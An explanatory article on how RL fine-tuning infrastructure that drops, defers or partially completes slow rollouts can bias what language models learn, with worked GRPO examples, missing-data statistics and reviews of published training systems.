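# How throughput-driven batch composition affects what reinforcement learning fine-tuning reinforces

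## How a training batch is assembled, and why slow responses are a problem

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers use the method to improve mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, and to shape tone and safety behaviour. Earlier stages use a fixed set of texts, but in this one the model generates its own training data as it goes, and only the attempts that reach a training batch affect the model.

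Training runs can be very large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of training in which about 10,500 processors (GPUs) produced more than 100 million attempts. At that scale, one per cent idle time is equivalent to leaving about a hundred GPUs unused. Engineers have therefore worked hard to keep the hardware busy, and some of their methods change which attempts the model learns from.

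### One training step

A training step begins with a set of prompts, say 128 mathematics problems. The model writes several complete attempts at each one. Each attempt, including any tool calls the model makes, is called a rollout, or in many papers a trajectory. Rollouts for the same prompt differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. All the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Groups of eight are common in research, and He, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *History Rhymes* that their production runs usually use groups of sixteen.

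The next step is to score each rollout with a number called the reward. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code, it can run tests. Where no such check exists, a second language model often scores the rollout. In the simplest scheme, a correct rollout gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

A reward on its own is not yet an instruction to the optimiser, which needs to know whether a rollout did better or worse than the model could have expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model to make that estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without one and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of ways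 to make generation cheaper, write the advantage of rollout *i* as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take a group of eight with three correct answers. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each correct rollout lies 0.625 above the mean and each wrong one 0.375 below it. The variance is (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8 = 0.234, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.484. So each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance arrives at +1.21 and −0.72.)

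The advantage of a correct answer depends on how many other answers in its group are correct. The same answer would get +2.65 as the only success among eight, but +0.38 as one of seven successes. If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating it takes as much compute as generating any other. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would leave advantages of +0.625 and −0.375 in the worked example.

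The last part of the step is the update. A positive advantage makes every token of the rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes every token less likely, and zero leaves the model alone. Setting aside an optional term that holds the model close to its starting point, GRPO maximises the group's average of a quantity $S_i$, which it computes for each rollout *i* as

$$S_i = \frac{m_{i,1} + m_{i,2} + \dots + m_{i,L_i}}{L_i}, \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,\hat{A}_i\bigr)$$

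Here $L_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its $t$-th token. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives that token divided by the probability it gave the token when generating it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

Length affects the update even when every rollout arrives. Dividing by $L_i$ gives every rollout the same total weight regardless of length, so each token in a long rollout counts for less. In a numerical example of Lambert's, with two rollouts of four and seven tokens and equal advantages, the weight per token is 0.25 in the short rollout and 0.14 in the long one. Other algorithms, including DAPO, weight all tokens equally, which gives long rollouts more influence than short ones.

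### Waiting for the last rollout

In synchronous training, generation, scoring and updating happen in sequence. The update waits until the last rollout in the batch has finished, and the next batch waits for the update. This ensures that every rollout comes from the current version of the model. Researchers call this on-policy training, and the theory behind the algorithms assumes it.

Asynchronous training reduces the wait. Typically, one pool of GPUs generates rollouts continuously while another trains on those it has received and periodically sends updated weights back to the first. By the time the trainer uses a rollout, the model may have been updated several times since the version that generated it. The number of those updates is the rollout's staleness. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan, gives the standard rule that staleness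 must not exceed a fixed limit *K*. Slow rollouts tend to be the stalest, because the trainer keeps updating the model while they are still running.

One slow rollout can hold up a whole synchronous cluster because a language model generates tokens in sequence. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an answer of 10,000 tokens ordinarily takes 10,000 successive passes through the model. Extra processors can speed up each pass somewhat, but they cannot run the passes in parallel. GPUs with shorter answers finish early and sit idle. Those still working become less efficient as their rollouts finish, because each pass requires reading the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one rollout as for many. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both losses on a mathematics task and a database-query task, and found that together they consumed 17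 to 40 per cent of the GPU hours in each step.

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the stages of a synchronous training step for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. Generation took 72 per cent of the time on mathematics, 66 per cent on code and 71 per cent on tasks judged by a language model. Scoring took between 5 and 13 per cent, and the update took a little over a fifth.

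Other groups report that generation takes from about half to more than nine tenths of a training step's time, and much of this variation follows the length of the answers. In a test included in Gholipour and colleagues' survey, generation took 49 per cent of a step on ordinary production-style requests and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning. In a study by He and colleagues, which used a larger model and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, the share was 84 per cent for code and 91 per cent for mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 or more, it passed 95 per cent. Answers also tend to lengthen during training. In one of that study's runs, the mean length rose from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 within 320 steps.

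The spread of response lengths matters more than the average. In the RollPacker tests, three quarters of the responses had at most 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Hu and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile response was more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public mathematics dataset and in Meituan's production runs. In measurements by He and colleagues, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase. *BatchGen* (2026) reports the most uneven figures, with the last eight or fewer rollouts from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, each over 40,000 tokens, taking up 30 to 80 per cent of generation time.

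A straggler is a rollout that takes much longer than the others in its batch. A rollout can be a straggler without generating many tokens, because when a model works as an agent, the rollout's time includes waiting for tools, such as for a test suite to run or a website to load. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest agent rollout takes more than four times the median completion time. *Forge*, the Chinese developer MiniMax's account of the system that trained its M2.5 model, reports completion times ranging from seconds for a simple call to hours for a long chain of reasoning.

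*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple limit on what better scheduling can achieve. Generation takes at least as long as the average work per engine (a small set of GPUs that serves one copy of the model), and at least as long as the longest single request. On every workload tested, the longest request was the larger of the two and so set the minimum generation time.

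| Workload | Average work per engine (s) | Longest request (s) | Measured generation time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-and-text requests | 37.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| Same source, longer tail | 74.0 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Same source, stretched tail | 153.4 | 200.7 | 201.4 |
| Artificial pool with rare stragglers | 13.4 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Coding agent | 389.5 | 540.0 | 540.1 |
| Mixed tasks | 175.5 | 236.6 | 236.6 |
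| Competition mathematics, 8,000-token limit | 521.0 | 643.8 | 643.9 |
| Competition mathematics, 16,000-token limit | 1,530.1 | 1,945.4 | 1,945.5 |

Most of these workloads replay or imitate recorded response lengths, so they test scheduling more than learning. The exception is the competition problems, where the model's own reasoning determined the response length, up to the limit, and the pattern is the same. The team also tried a dispatcher that knew the length of every answer in advance and could place each one on the best engine. On the second workload in the table, it cut the step from 90.0 seconds to 89.8. Better placement does very little about a straggler because some engine still has to generate the whole response.

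Asynchronous training doesn't eliminate idle time either. In the same tests, engines stood idle for 17 per cent of the generation window under synchronous training, 22 per cent when rollouts could be one version old and 27 per cent when they could be two versions old. The extra rollouts that keep the trainer supplied pile up on engines that are already busy. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that in asynchronous systems, waiting for data between generation and training can leave GPUs idle for up to 60 per cent of an iteration, depending on how an operator divides them between the two jobs. The 32-billion-weight version of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training.

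### Where a rollout can drop out

Some remedies leave the batch unchanged. Only the weight update has to wait for the last rollout, so a system from Jacob and colleagues starts the training computation on finished groups while slower rollouts are still running. It completed training up to 1.36 times as fast as the standard setup. A method from He and colleagues speeds up generation itself. It uses the model's earlier answers to the same prompt to guess several tokens at a time, and the model then checks the guesses in a single pass.

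Other practices alter what goes into the batch, to save time or to avoid spending the update on rollouts that are useless or broken. A rollout that has started, or a prompt that the system has drawn, can lose its influence at four points:

- It may be postponed: the system sets a slow prompt or rollout aside for a later step (deferral), as RollPacker does with prompts that produce long answers.
- It may be outrun: the system starts more prompts or rollouts than the batch needs and keeps the first to finish (overcommitment).
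- It may be filtered: every rollout in the group earns the same reward, so the system drops the group and draws another prompt, a practice known as dynamic sampling.
- It may be discarded: the rollout runs too long, grows too stale or fails for a technical reason, and the system deletes it or gives its tokens no weight in the update (loss masking), as TAILROLL does with the stragglers it stops early.

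A real system may combine several of these. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's asynchronous training excludes the tokens of a long rollout that are too stale from the update and keeps the rest. It also removes rollouts in which the environment failed. If more than half of a group's rollouts remain, it copies valid ones to bring the group back to full size; otherwise it discards the whole group.

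Whether leaving slow rollouts out of a batch matters depends on why they are slow. Some are slow because of the hardware or its load. The slowest rollout in Jacob and colleagues' database task took 157 seconds on eight high-end GPUs and 432 seconds on four cheaper ones. In the TAILROLL tests, a rollout on an engine handling 256 at once ran at half the speed of one running alone. If these were the only causes, a batch without the slow rollouts would be a smaller sample of the same behaviour. But a rollout's time also depends on the length of the answer and the number of tools called, and both vary with the problem and how the model approaches it.

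Developers of these systems disagree about how valuable the slowest rollouts are. Hu and colleagues consider the longest rollouts essential because these contain the complex reasoning that training is meant to encourage. The TAILROLL team argues that completing a straggler may add little once enough other rollouts in its group have finished. MiniMax warns that a scheduler that takes whatever finishes first will fill early training with short, easy tasks. Gao and colleagues maintain that postponing prompts changes only their order, while Jacob and colleagues object that it skews the training sample.

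The question underlying these disagreements is whether all rollouts have the same inclusion probability, the chance that a rollout, once started, contributes to an update. If the chance is the same for hard and easy problems, careful and hasty answers, and an honest "I don't know" and a confident guess, then leaving rollouts out mostly just wastes computation. If it isn't, the rollouts that drop out may differ systematically from those that stay.

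## When leaving rollouts out changes what is learned

Unequal inclusion probabilities can change what the model learns, depending on how they enter the expected update. We can work out most of this with simple algebra.

### The update as a weighted sum

Write $p(x)$ for the chance that the system draws prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the chance that the model responds with rollout $y$. Let $c(x,y)$ be the rollout's contribution, which is its advantage multiplied by the direction in which the weights must move to make that rollout more likely. If every rollout reaches the trainer, the expected update is

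$$g = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)$$

Now let $w(x,y)$ be the inclusion probability. A rollout that arrives only half the time counts half as much, so the expected update becomes

$$g_w = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)\, c(x,y) = \bar{w}\, g + \mathrm{Cov}(w, c)$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average inclusion probability. The covariance measures, for each of the model's weights, whether rollouts that arrive more often than average also contribute more than average. (The formulas ignore clipping and treat advantages as fixed.)

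When inclusion is unrelated to contribution, the covariance is zero and the update is $\bar{w}g$, which is smaller than $g$ but points the same way, as if the learning rate had been lowered. Otherwise, the covariance adds a second vector, which changes the update's direction unless it is parallel to $g$. Drawing replacements until the batch is full in effect divides both terms by $\bar{w}$, which restores the update's size but leaves the bias. Dividing each contribution by its inclusion probability would remove the bias, as *PS-PPO* (2026) proves for rollouts cut at random points, but only if the developer knows that probability.

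Uneven inclusion does no harm where the contributions are zero anyway, which is why filtering out zero-variance groups can be neutral.

Advantages aren't really fixed, though. A missing rollout also changes the average against which the system judges the rest of its group. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, handle this by rewriting a group's update, without the division by the standard deviation, as an average over pairs of rollouts. Each pair contributes

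$$h_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

where $s_i$ is the direction that makes rollout $i$ more likely. Two rollouts with the same reward contribute nothing as a pair. A group of eight with three correct answers has 28 pairs, and 15 of them match a correct answer with a wrong one. Losing one correct rollout removes five of those 15 comparisons, while losing a wrong one removes three. The relevant quantity is therefore the chance that both members of a pair arrive. If it is the same for every pair, the expected update keeps its direction.

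### Missing data and length bias

Statisticians have dealt with this problem for a long time. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the conditions under which an analyst may ignore whatever caused some of the data to go missing. A textbook chapter, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains the categories that grew out of that work with the example of a weighing scale:

- If the battery dies, every object has the same chance of going unweighed. The data are missing completely at random.
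- If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has noted the surface each time, the data are missing at random. The chance of a gap is equal among cases that look alike in the records.
- If the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the very values that are missing.

The term "missing at random" is misleading. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains that data missing at random can differ systematically from the observed data, as long as other recorded variables fully account for the difference.

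All three kinds of missing data occur in training. If a machine crashes for reasons unrelated to its workload, the lost rollouts are missing completely at random. If lateness depends only on which dataset a prompt came from, the late rollouts are missing at random. If responses that would have scored well take longer than other responses to the same prompt, the late rollouts are missing not at random.

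Although the rollouts here are missing at random, an average over the surviving ones still over-represents the datasets that finish quickly. A developer who has the records can correct for that. Rubin makes a similar point in his abstract: inferences from sampling distributions require data to be "observed at random" as well as missing at random.

The third kind is harder to deal with because the surviving data may show no sign of it. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that Rubin's missing-at-random condition is untestable. A developer is better off than most analysts here because, unlike a missing survey reply, a late rollout can be finished and scored.

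A second body of work describes what the surviving sample looks like. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, considers events that enter the record with a probability $w(y)$ that depends on the event itself. If the events originally follow the distribution $p(y)$, the recorded ones follow

$$p_w(y) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\mathrm{E}[w]}$$

where $\mathrm{E}[w]$ is the average of $w$ over all events. A batch that a system tops up until it is full follows this distribution.

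Rao's best-known example concerns skulls from ancient graves at Jebel Moya in Sudan. Researchers could measure the capacity of intact skulls but not broken ones, and they usually averaged the measurements they had. Rao used the other dimensions of the broken skulls to estimate their capacity. In at least two series, the broken skulls had a larger average estimated capacity than the intact ones. Large skulls evidently broke more often, so the usual average was too low.

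Sampling is length-biased when an item's chance of being recorded is proportional to its size or duration. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) illustrates this with a person who arrives at a bus stop at an arbitrary moment. The person is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so the gaps passengers experience are longer, on average, than the gaps in the timetable.

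A training cluster can overrepresent long rollouts or short ones, depending on which rollouts are counted and when. Suppose 100 slots each run one rollout after another. Short rollouts take 10 minutes, long ones take 60, and equal numbers of each are started. In a steady state, six in seven of the rollouts running at any moment are long, because each long one occupies its slot for six times as long. Completed rollouts, counted over many hours, are half long and half short, just like those started. But at the beginning of the run, roughly the first 97 rollouts to finish are all short, because the first long one takes an hour to finish.

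Two developers describe this start-up effect in their own systems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short sequences dominate the first training batches. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* warns that training on rollouts in the order they finish could create spurious correlations between response length and reward. DeepSeek tries to offset the early excess of short samples partly by discarding some of them, which is itself a form of selection.

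### A guess or a careful answer

Suppose a model guesses quickly on half its attempts and checks its answer carefully on the other half. Guesses are right 40 per cent of the time and checked answers 80 per cent. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.6. With large groups and no division by the standard deviation, checked answers have an average advantage of +0.2 and guesses −0.2. Checked answers are half the attempts, so they contribute a push towards checking of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per attempt.

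If the system sets a deadline, all the guesses and wrong careful answers meet it, but half of the correct careful answers miss it and are left out. Per 100 attempts, the system keeps 20 correct careful answers, 10 wrong careful answers, 20 correct guesses and 30 wrong guesses. The average reward of these 80 is 0.5. Among them, careful answers are 67 per cent accurate, so their advantage is 0.167, and 30 of them in 100 attempts give a push of 0.05. The model still learns to check, but half as strongly as it would without the deadline.

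If fewer than one in six of the correct careful answers finish in time, training reinforces guessing instead of careful answering. At one in ten, the system keeps four correct careful answers and ten wrong ones, so careful answers look 29 per cent accurate, against 40 per cent for guesses. The error comes entirely from the missing answers, since every reward in the batch is correct.

| What misses the deadline | Apparent accuracy of careful answers | Push towards checking, per attempt started | Push towards checking, per attempt kept |
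|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| Half of all attempts, at random | 80% | +0.050 | +0.100 |
| Half of careful answers, right or wrong | 80% | +0.067 | +0.089 |
| Half of correct careful answers | 67% | +0.050 | +0.063 |
| Nine in ten correct careful answers | 29% | −0.013 | −0.020 |
| Half of wrong careful answers | 89% | +0.116 | +0.122 |

Dropping attempts at random halves the push per attempt started but doesn't change the push per attempt kept, so a full batch would be as good as before. When lateness depends on the method but not on whether the answer is right, the push weakens but cannot reverse, because the measured accuracy of careful answers stays at 80 per cent however few are kept. The push can reverse only if lateness also depends on correctness.

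The bias can also favour careful answers. The slow ones may be those in which the model is repeating itself or following a dead end. If half of the wrong careful answers miss the deadline, the push towards checking rises to 0.116, and if all of them do, to 0.133. Training then reinforces checking too strongly because wrong careful answers are missing from the batch.

Real data give some support to this second pattern. *SortedRL* (2026), which describes a scheduler that sorts rollouts by length, finds that longer responses tend to score lower. This is partly because long responses are more likely to hit the length limit and get cut off. But the comparison also includes responses to different prompts, and harder prompts produce both longer responses and more mistakes, so it doesn't show whether slower responses to the same prompt are worse.

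Two systems with the same deadline that lose the same rollouts can train in opposite directions, depending on how they compute the group average. The figures above assume that the system recomputes the average from the rollouts it keeps. The blogger kalomaze points out in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that the DAPO algorithm computes advantages first and masks overlong rollouts afterwards. Suppose half of the correct careful answers are late, but the system counts their true scores in the average before dropping them. The average stays at 0.6. The remaining careful answers contribute +0.02 per attempt and the guesses −0.10, which no longer cancel, so the net push towards checking is half the gap between them, or 0.06. The push stays positive even if every correct careful answer is late, because the wrong guesses still drive the model away from guessing. If the late answers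 count as wrong in the average, as they would if the system cut them off before they gave a result, the push is 0.04, and it reverses once fewer than about 27 per cent of the correct careful answers finish in time.

### Curricula, length penalties and staleness

Selection by deadline is easy to confuse with a curriculum, which is a deliberate choice about which prompts to train on and when. *LSPO* (2025) is a curriculum that also selects by length. It filters out zero-variance groups, computes the average response length for each remaining prompt, and keeps prompts according to where that average falls in the batch's distribution. Both kinds of selection are a $w$ in the formula, but LSPO's is a documented design choice that can be compared with alternatives, while a deadline's depends on how busy the hardware is and may change when someone adds GPUs.

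Some methods deliberately select rollouts by outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages only over the successful rollouts for each prompt, and proves that this gives an unbiased gradient estimate for a different objective from the usual one. With eight rollouts per prompt, the expected gradient is 5.7 times the ordinary one on a prompt that the model solves 10 per cent of the time, but only 1.1 times on one that it solves 90 per cent of the time. Leaving out the failed rollouts therefore gives harder prompts more weight. Selection isn't a mistake in itself, but it changes the objective, and when a deadline determines which rollouts are kept, the new objective may be one that nobody has examined.

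A length penalty keeps long responses in the batch but lowers their reward. DeepSeek's model takes an instruction specifying how much effort to spend, from 1 to 100. During training, the system deducts an amount from the reward that grows with the number of reasoning tokens, up to a cap. The deduction per token is smaller when the requested effort is higher, and the system compares responses only with others at the same effort level.

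Leaving out a late rollout has the same effect on the expected update as giving it the average score of the rollouts that were kept. In the example where half of the correct careful answers are late, counting those answers at their true score of 1 gives a push towards checking of 0.10. Leaving them out is equivalent to scoring them 0.5, which reduces the push to 0.05. Keeping them but scoring them 0 as a penalty gives no push at all, and if fewer than half finish on time, the penalty creates a push against checking. The penalty is therefore harsher than exclusion on slow successes. When a slow rollout is a failure, however, excluding it is more lenient than counting it at its true score, because the failure no longer counts against the behaviour that produced it.

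kalomaze's main objection to masking long rollouts is that it creates no pressure against whatever made them long. Nobody filters out long answers in deployment, so users will meet behaviour that training never corrected. The argument is sound for the excluded rollout itself. But as the example shows, exclusion can still shift the model towards shorter answers by withholding credit from the method that produces long ones.

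Staleness concerns which version of the model wrote a rollout, while selection concerns whether the rollout arrives. *COPC* (2026) sets out the standard correction for staleness, which multiplies each token's contribution by the probability ratio $\rho$ already used in GRPO. This ratio does not depend on $w$, so even a perfect correction would only make old rollouts a fair substitute for new ones that had gone through the same deadline. A synchronous system that drops its slowest rollouts has no staleness but can still have a selection bias.

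Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that the two do interact. They split a rollout's staleness into the part that builds up during generation and the part added while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of a rollout, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses it at version 15. Its tokens are four versions old on average, with one version from generation and three from waiting. Staleness also does harm of its own. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a looser limit on age slowed early learning, most clearly when rollouts could be eight versions old.

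Discarding the oldest rollouts limits staleness but again selects against hard problems, because hard problems tend to produce long rollouts and the stalest rollouts tend to be long. Li and colleagues measured a fixed model's responses and found that groups with lower accuracy tended to be staler. A system that discarded rollouts by age also got higher training rewards late in the run than synchronous training did, which the team suggests may partly reflect easier data rather than a better model. Their own method therefore gives a rollout's age less weight when the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to its tokens.

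DeepSeek also treats staleness and length bias as separate problems. It masks tokens that are too stale, and it limits how many rollouts from each dataset can run at once in order to control length bias.

### Between prompts and within a prompt

The covariance in the weighted-update formula has two parts. One comes from differences between prompts in how often their rollouts arrive, and the other from differences among the responses to a single prompt.

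Selection between prompts changes the mix of problems. If the system loses whole groups for reasons that depend only on the prompt, comparisons within the remaining groups are still fair. The model learns the right thing from each prompt it trains on, but may see too few problems of one kind. Selection within a prompt distorts what the model learns from that prompt. In the guess-or-check reversal, for example, the batch makes the worse method look better on the same problem.

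Selection between prompts can still reverse a general habit if different prompts favour different habits. Suppose half of the prompts are the hard ones in the example, where the push towards checking is +0.10. On the other half, a guess is right 90 per cent of the time and checking only 80 per cent, because checking sometimes leads the model to abandon a correct answer, so the push is −0.025. The average push over all prompts is +0.0375, which favours checking. If fewer than a quarter of the hard groups reach the batch, the total turns negative. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt may still learn to check only where it helps, and losing hard groups would then mostly slow its learning. How far a habit carries over from one kind of prompt to another is an empirical question.

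*Seer* (2025), which describes a system for faster synchronous training, reports that responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. This suggests that much of the selection by length favors some prompts over others. Similar lengths also leave less room for bias within a prompt, but some can remain, since the shorter responses may finish before a deadline and the longer ones after it.

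Dropping whole groups can also select among responses to the same prompt, not only between prompts. A group is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes, so a group in which the model checked its work in several rollouts is more likely to be late than one for the same prompt in which it mostly guessed. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are careful, each careful answer has an independent one-in-two chance of running late, and one late answer is enough to lose the group. Careful answers then make up a third of the responses in the surviving groups, the same share as if the system had dropped the late answers one by one.

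## Putting slow rollouts off until later

Deferral gives every slow prompt or rollout another chance to reach the trainer, but whether this avoids these biases depends on what the trainer eventually receives. Some systems save the unfinished response and complete it later, while others discard it and have the model answer the prompt again. In both cases, the model has changed by the time it resumes or starts over.

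### Three forms of deferral

RollPacker, the system from Gao and colleagues, postpones whole prompts. By default, each training step uses 128 prompts with eight responses each. Most steps are what the team calls short rounds, which work like this:

1. The system starts 160 prompts, a quarter more than it needs, with ten responses to each.
2. A prompt counts as finished once eight of its ten responses are complete.
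3. As soon as 128 prompts have finished, the system stops work on the other 32 and puts them in a queue.
4. After four short rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts. The next step is a long round, in which the model answers all of them from scratch. This time the system starts no surplus and waits for every response.

The current model generates every response, so staleness is zero. On its own, this scheduling made training 1.30 times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token limit, and 2.21 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token limit. The share of prompts queued depends on the surplus, regardless of how many are really slow. A surplus of a quarter postpones one prompt in five, and a surplus of a half would postpone one in three.

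Partial rollouts cut slow responses short, save the tokens and continue from them in later steps. Gao and colleagues credit the idea to the team behind Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version. In its experiments, the system requested 512 responses per step, trained on the first 256 to finish and stored the rest. In the next step, it resumed the stored responses before starting new ones. The weights had changed by then, so different versions of the model could write the beginning and end of a response. About 40 per cent of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier, unfinished responses, and no response involved more than five versions of the model.

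In asynchronous training, the trainer takes a batch as soon as enough rollouts have finished, and a slow rollout goes into a later batch. Systems differ in how they handle rollouts that are still running when the weights change. The system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* stops them between tokens and resumes them under the new weights, so it also produces partial rollouts. DORA, from Hu and colleagues, keeps several versions of the model loaded so that each rollout finishes under the version that started it.

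### Is reordering harmless?

Gao and colleagues argue that RollPacker changes only the order of training and not the underlying sample distribution, because every prompt eventually contributes to an update. They add that earlier research shows changing the order does not reduce accuracy, and their own accuracy curves nearly match those of standard synchronous training.

Slow responses are discarded, even though their prompts return later, apart from any still in the queue when training ends. Suppose the model's group of responses to a certain prompt is slow half the time, purely by chance. The system trains on the group if it is fast. Otherwise, it discards the group and the model tries again in a long round, where the new group is also slow half the time. The trainer therefore gets a slow group only a quarter of the time. More generally, if a group is slow with probability $q$, the group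 that reaches the trainer is slow with probability $q^2$ (ignoring changes in the model between the two attempts). The effect is modest for prompts that are nearly always slow, where 0.9 becomes 0.81, but large for prompts that are only sometimes slow, where 0.2 becomes 0.04.

This helps explain why Hu and colleagues class RollPacker with methods that discard long rollouts, while Gao and colleagues stress that it never permanently excludes a prompt. Both descriptions are accurate. How much the lost responses matter depends on how much response length varies for each prompt. Gao and colleagues observe that some difficult prompts produce long responses every time, and for those the second attempt is a fair substitute for the first. The bias is greater for prompts that the model sometimes answers quickly and sometimes works through at length, as in the example of guessing and checking.

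The claim that order doesn't matter is weaker. A preprint of the RollPacker paper cites three works for it, all about curriculum learning, a field that exists because a well-chosen order can help. The published version suggests that RollPacker acts as a natural curriculum, since shorter rollouts are often easier, and reports faster progress early in training. If order can speed up learning, it isn't neutral, and its effects may not always be good. The published version also cites several recent methods that "explicitly explore prompt reordering", but two of them, SPEED-RL and MoPPS, use estimates of difficulty to select which prompts to train on, rather than just reordering them.

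There is a mathematical reason to expect the effect of order to be small over a few steps. Let $G_S(\theta)$ and $G_L(\theta)$ be the expected updates from short and long prompts when the model has weights $\theta$, and let $\alpha$ be the learning rate. A short round followed by a long one moves the weights by

$$\alpha G_S(\theta) + \alpha G_L\bigl(\theta + \alpha G_S(\theta)\bigr) \approx \alpha\,(G_S + G_L) + \alpha^2 J_L G_S$$

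where $J_L$ describes how the long-prompt update changes as the weights move. Reversing the order would change only the last term, to $\alpha^2 J_S G_L$. With a small learning rate, that term is tiny in any one cycle. It can still build up over hundreds of steps, because the model generates its own data and each update alters the responses it will write next.

Separating long responses from short ones can also change how much each counts, depending on how the algorithm averages. Suppose four in five rollouts have 1,000 tokens and the fifth has 10,000. GRPO gives every rollout the same total weight, so the long ones have a fifth of the influence whether they are batched separately or not. If an algorithm instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, long rollouts have 71 per cent of the influence in mixed batches, since they contain 10,000 of every 14,000 tokens. With four short batches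 and one long one, their influence drops to a fifth. Combining RollPacker with such an algorithm would therefore make long rollouts count for much less, as well as changing the order in which they are used.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, code and general questions. For each model, they plot the average validation score under RollPacker and under veRL, a standard synchronous system. The comparison lasts about 80 steps, or 16 cycles of four short rounds and one long one, and they report no repeated runs. The results are reasonable evidence that the method causes no large, rapid loss of average accuracy. But accuracy on the hardest problems could fall without lowering the average if it rose elsewhere, and the curves don't show whether the model became less likely to produce long solutions or to answer "I don't know"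 when it couldn't solve a problem.

### Conflicting results on partial rollouts

Partial rollouts avoid the second draw because a long response stays in the system until it is complete. The drawback is staleness, since a newer model has to continue a line of reasoning that it might not have generated.

Zhou and colleagues found little sign of harm. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on three mathematics datasets with two algorithms, and tested each on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the difference in accuracy between partial rollouts and ordinary training, in percentage points.

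| Model and algorithm | DAPO-Math-17k | DeepScaleR | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | +0.6 | +1.1 | +8.2 |
| 4 billion, DAPO | −0.1 | +1.2 | +12.8 |
| 8 billion, GRPO | +0.4 | −0.7 | +2.6 |
| 8 billion, DAPO | +0.7 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average gain is 2.1 points, but it falls to 0.4 without two of the twelve comparisons. In several of the ordinary runs, responses grew rapidly late in training until every one hit the length limit, and test scores fell. The largest gains may therefore reflect failures in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that slightly stale data may have prevented the same failure in their own runs. This is possible, but they did not test it separately.

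*Seer*, a later paper by a team from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports the opposite result. The team compared strictly synchronous training with partial rollouts, set up as in APRIL, over 100 steps of training Moonlight, one of Moonshot's models. Every second step, they measured the model's reward on a fixed set of prompts. The two methods were close at first, but partial rollouts fell behind after about 50 steps and stayed behind. A 50-step comparison would have missed most of the difference, which is a reason to be cautious about RollPacker's 80 steps too.

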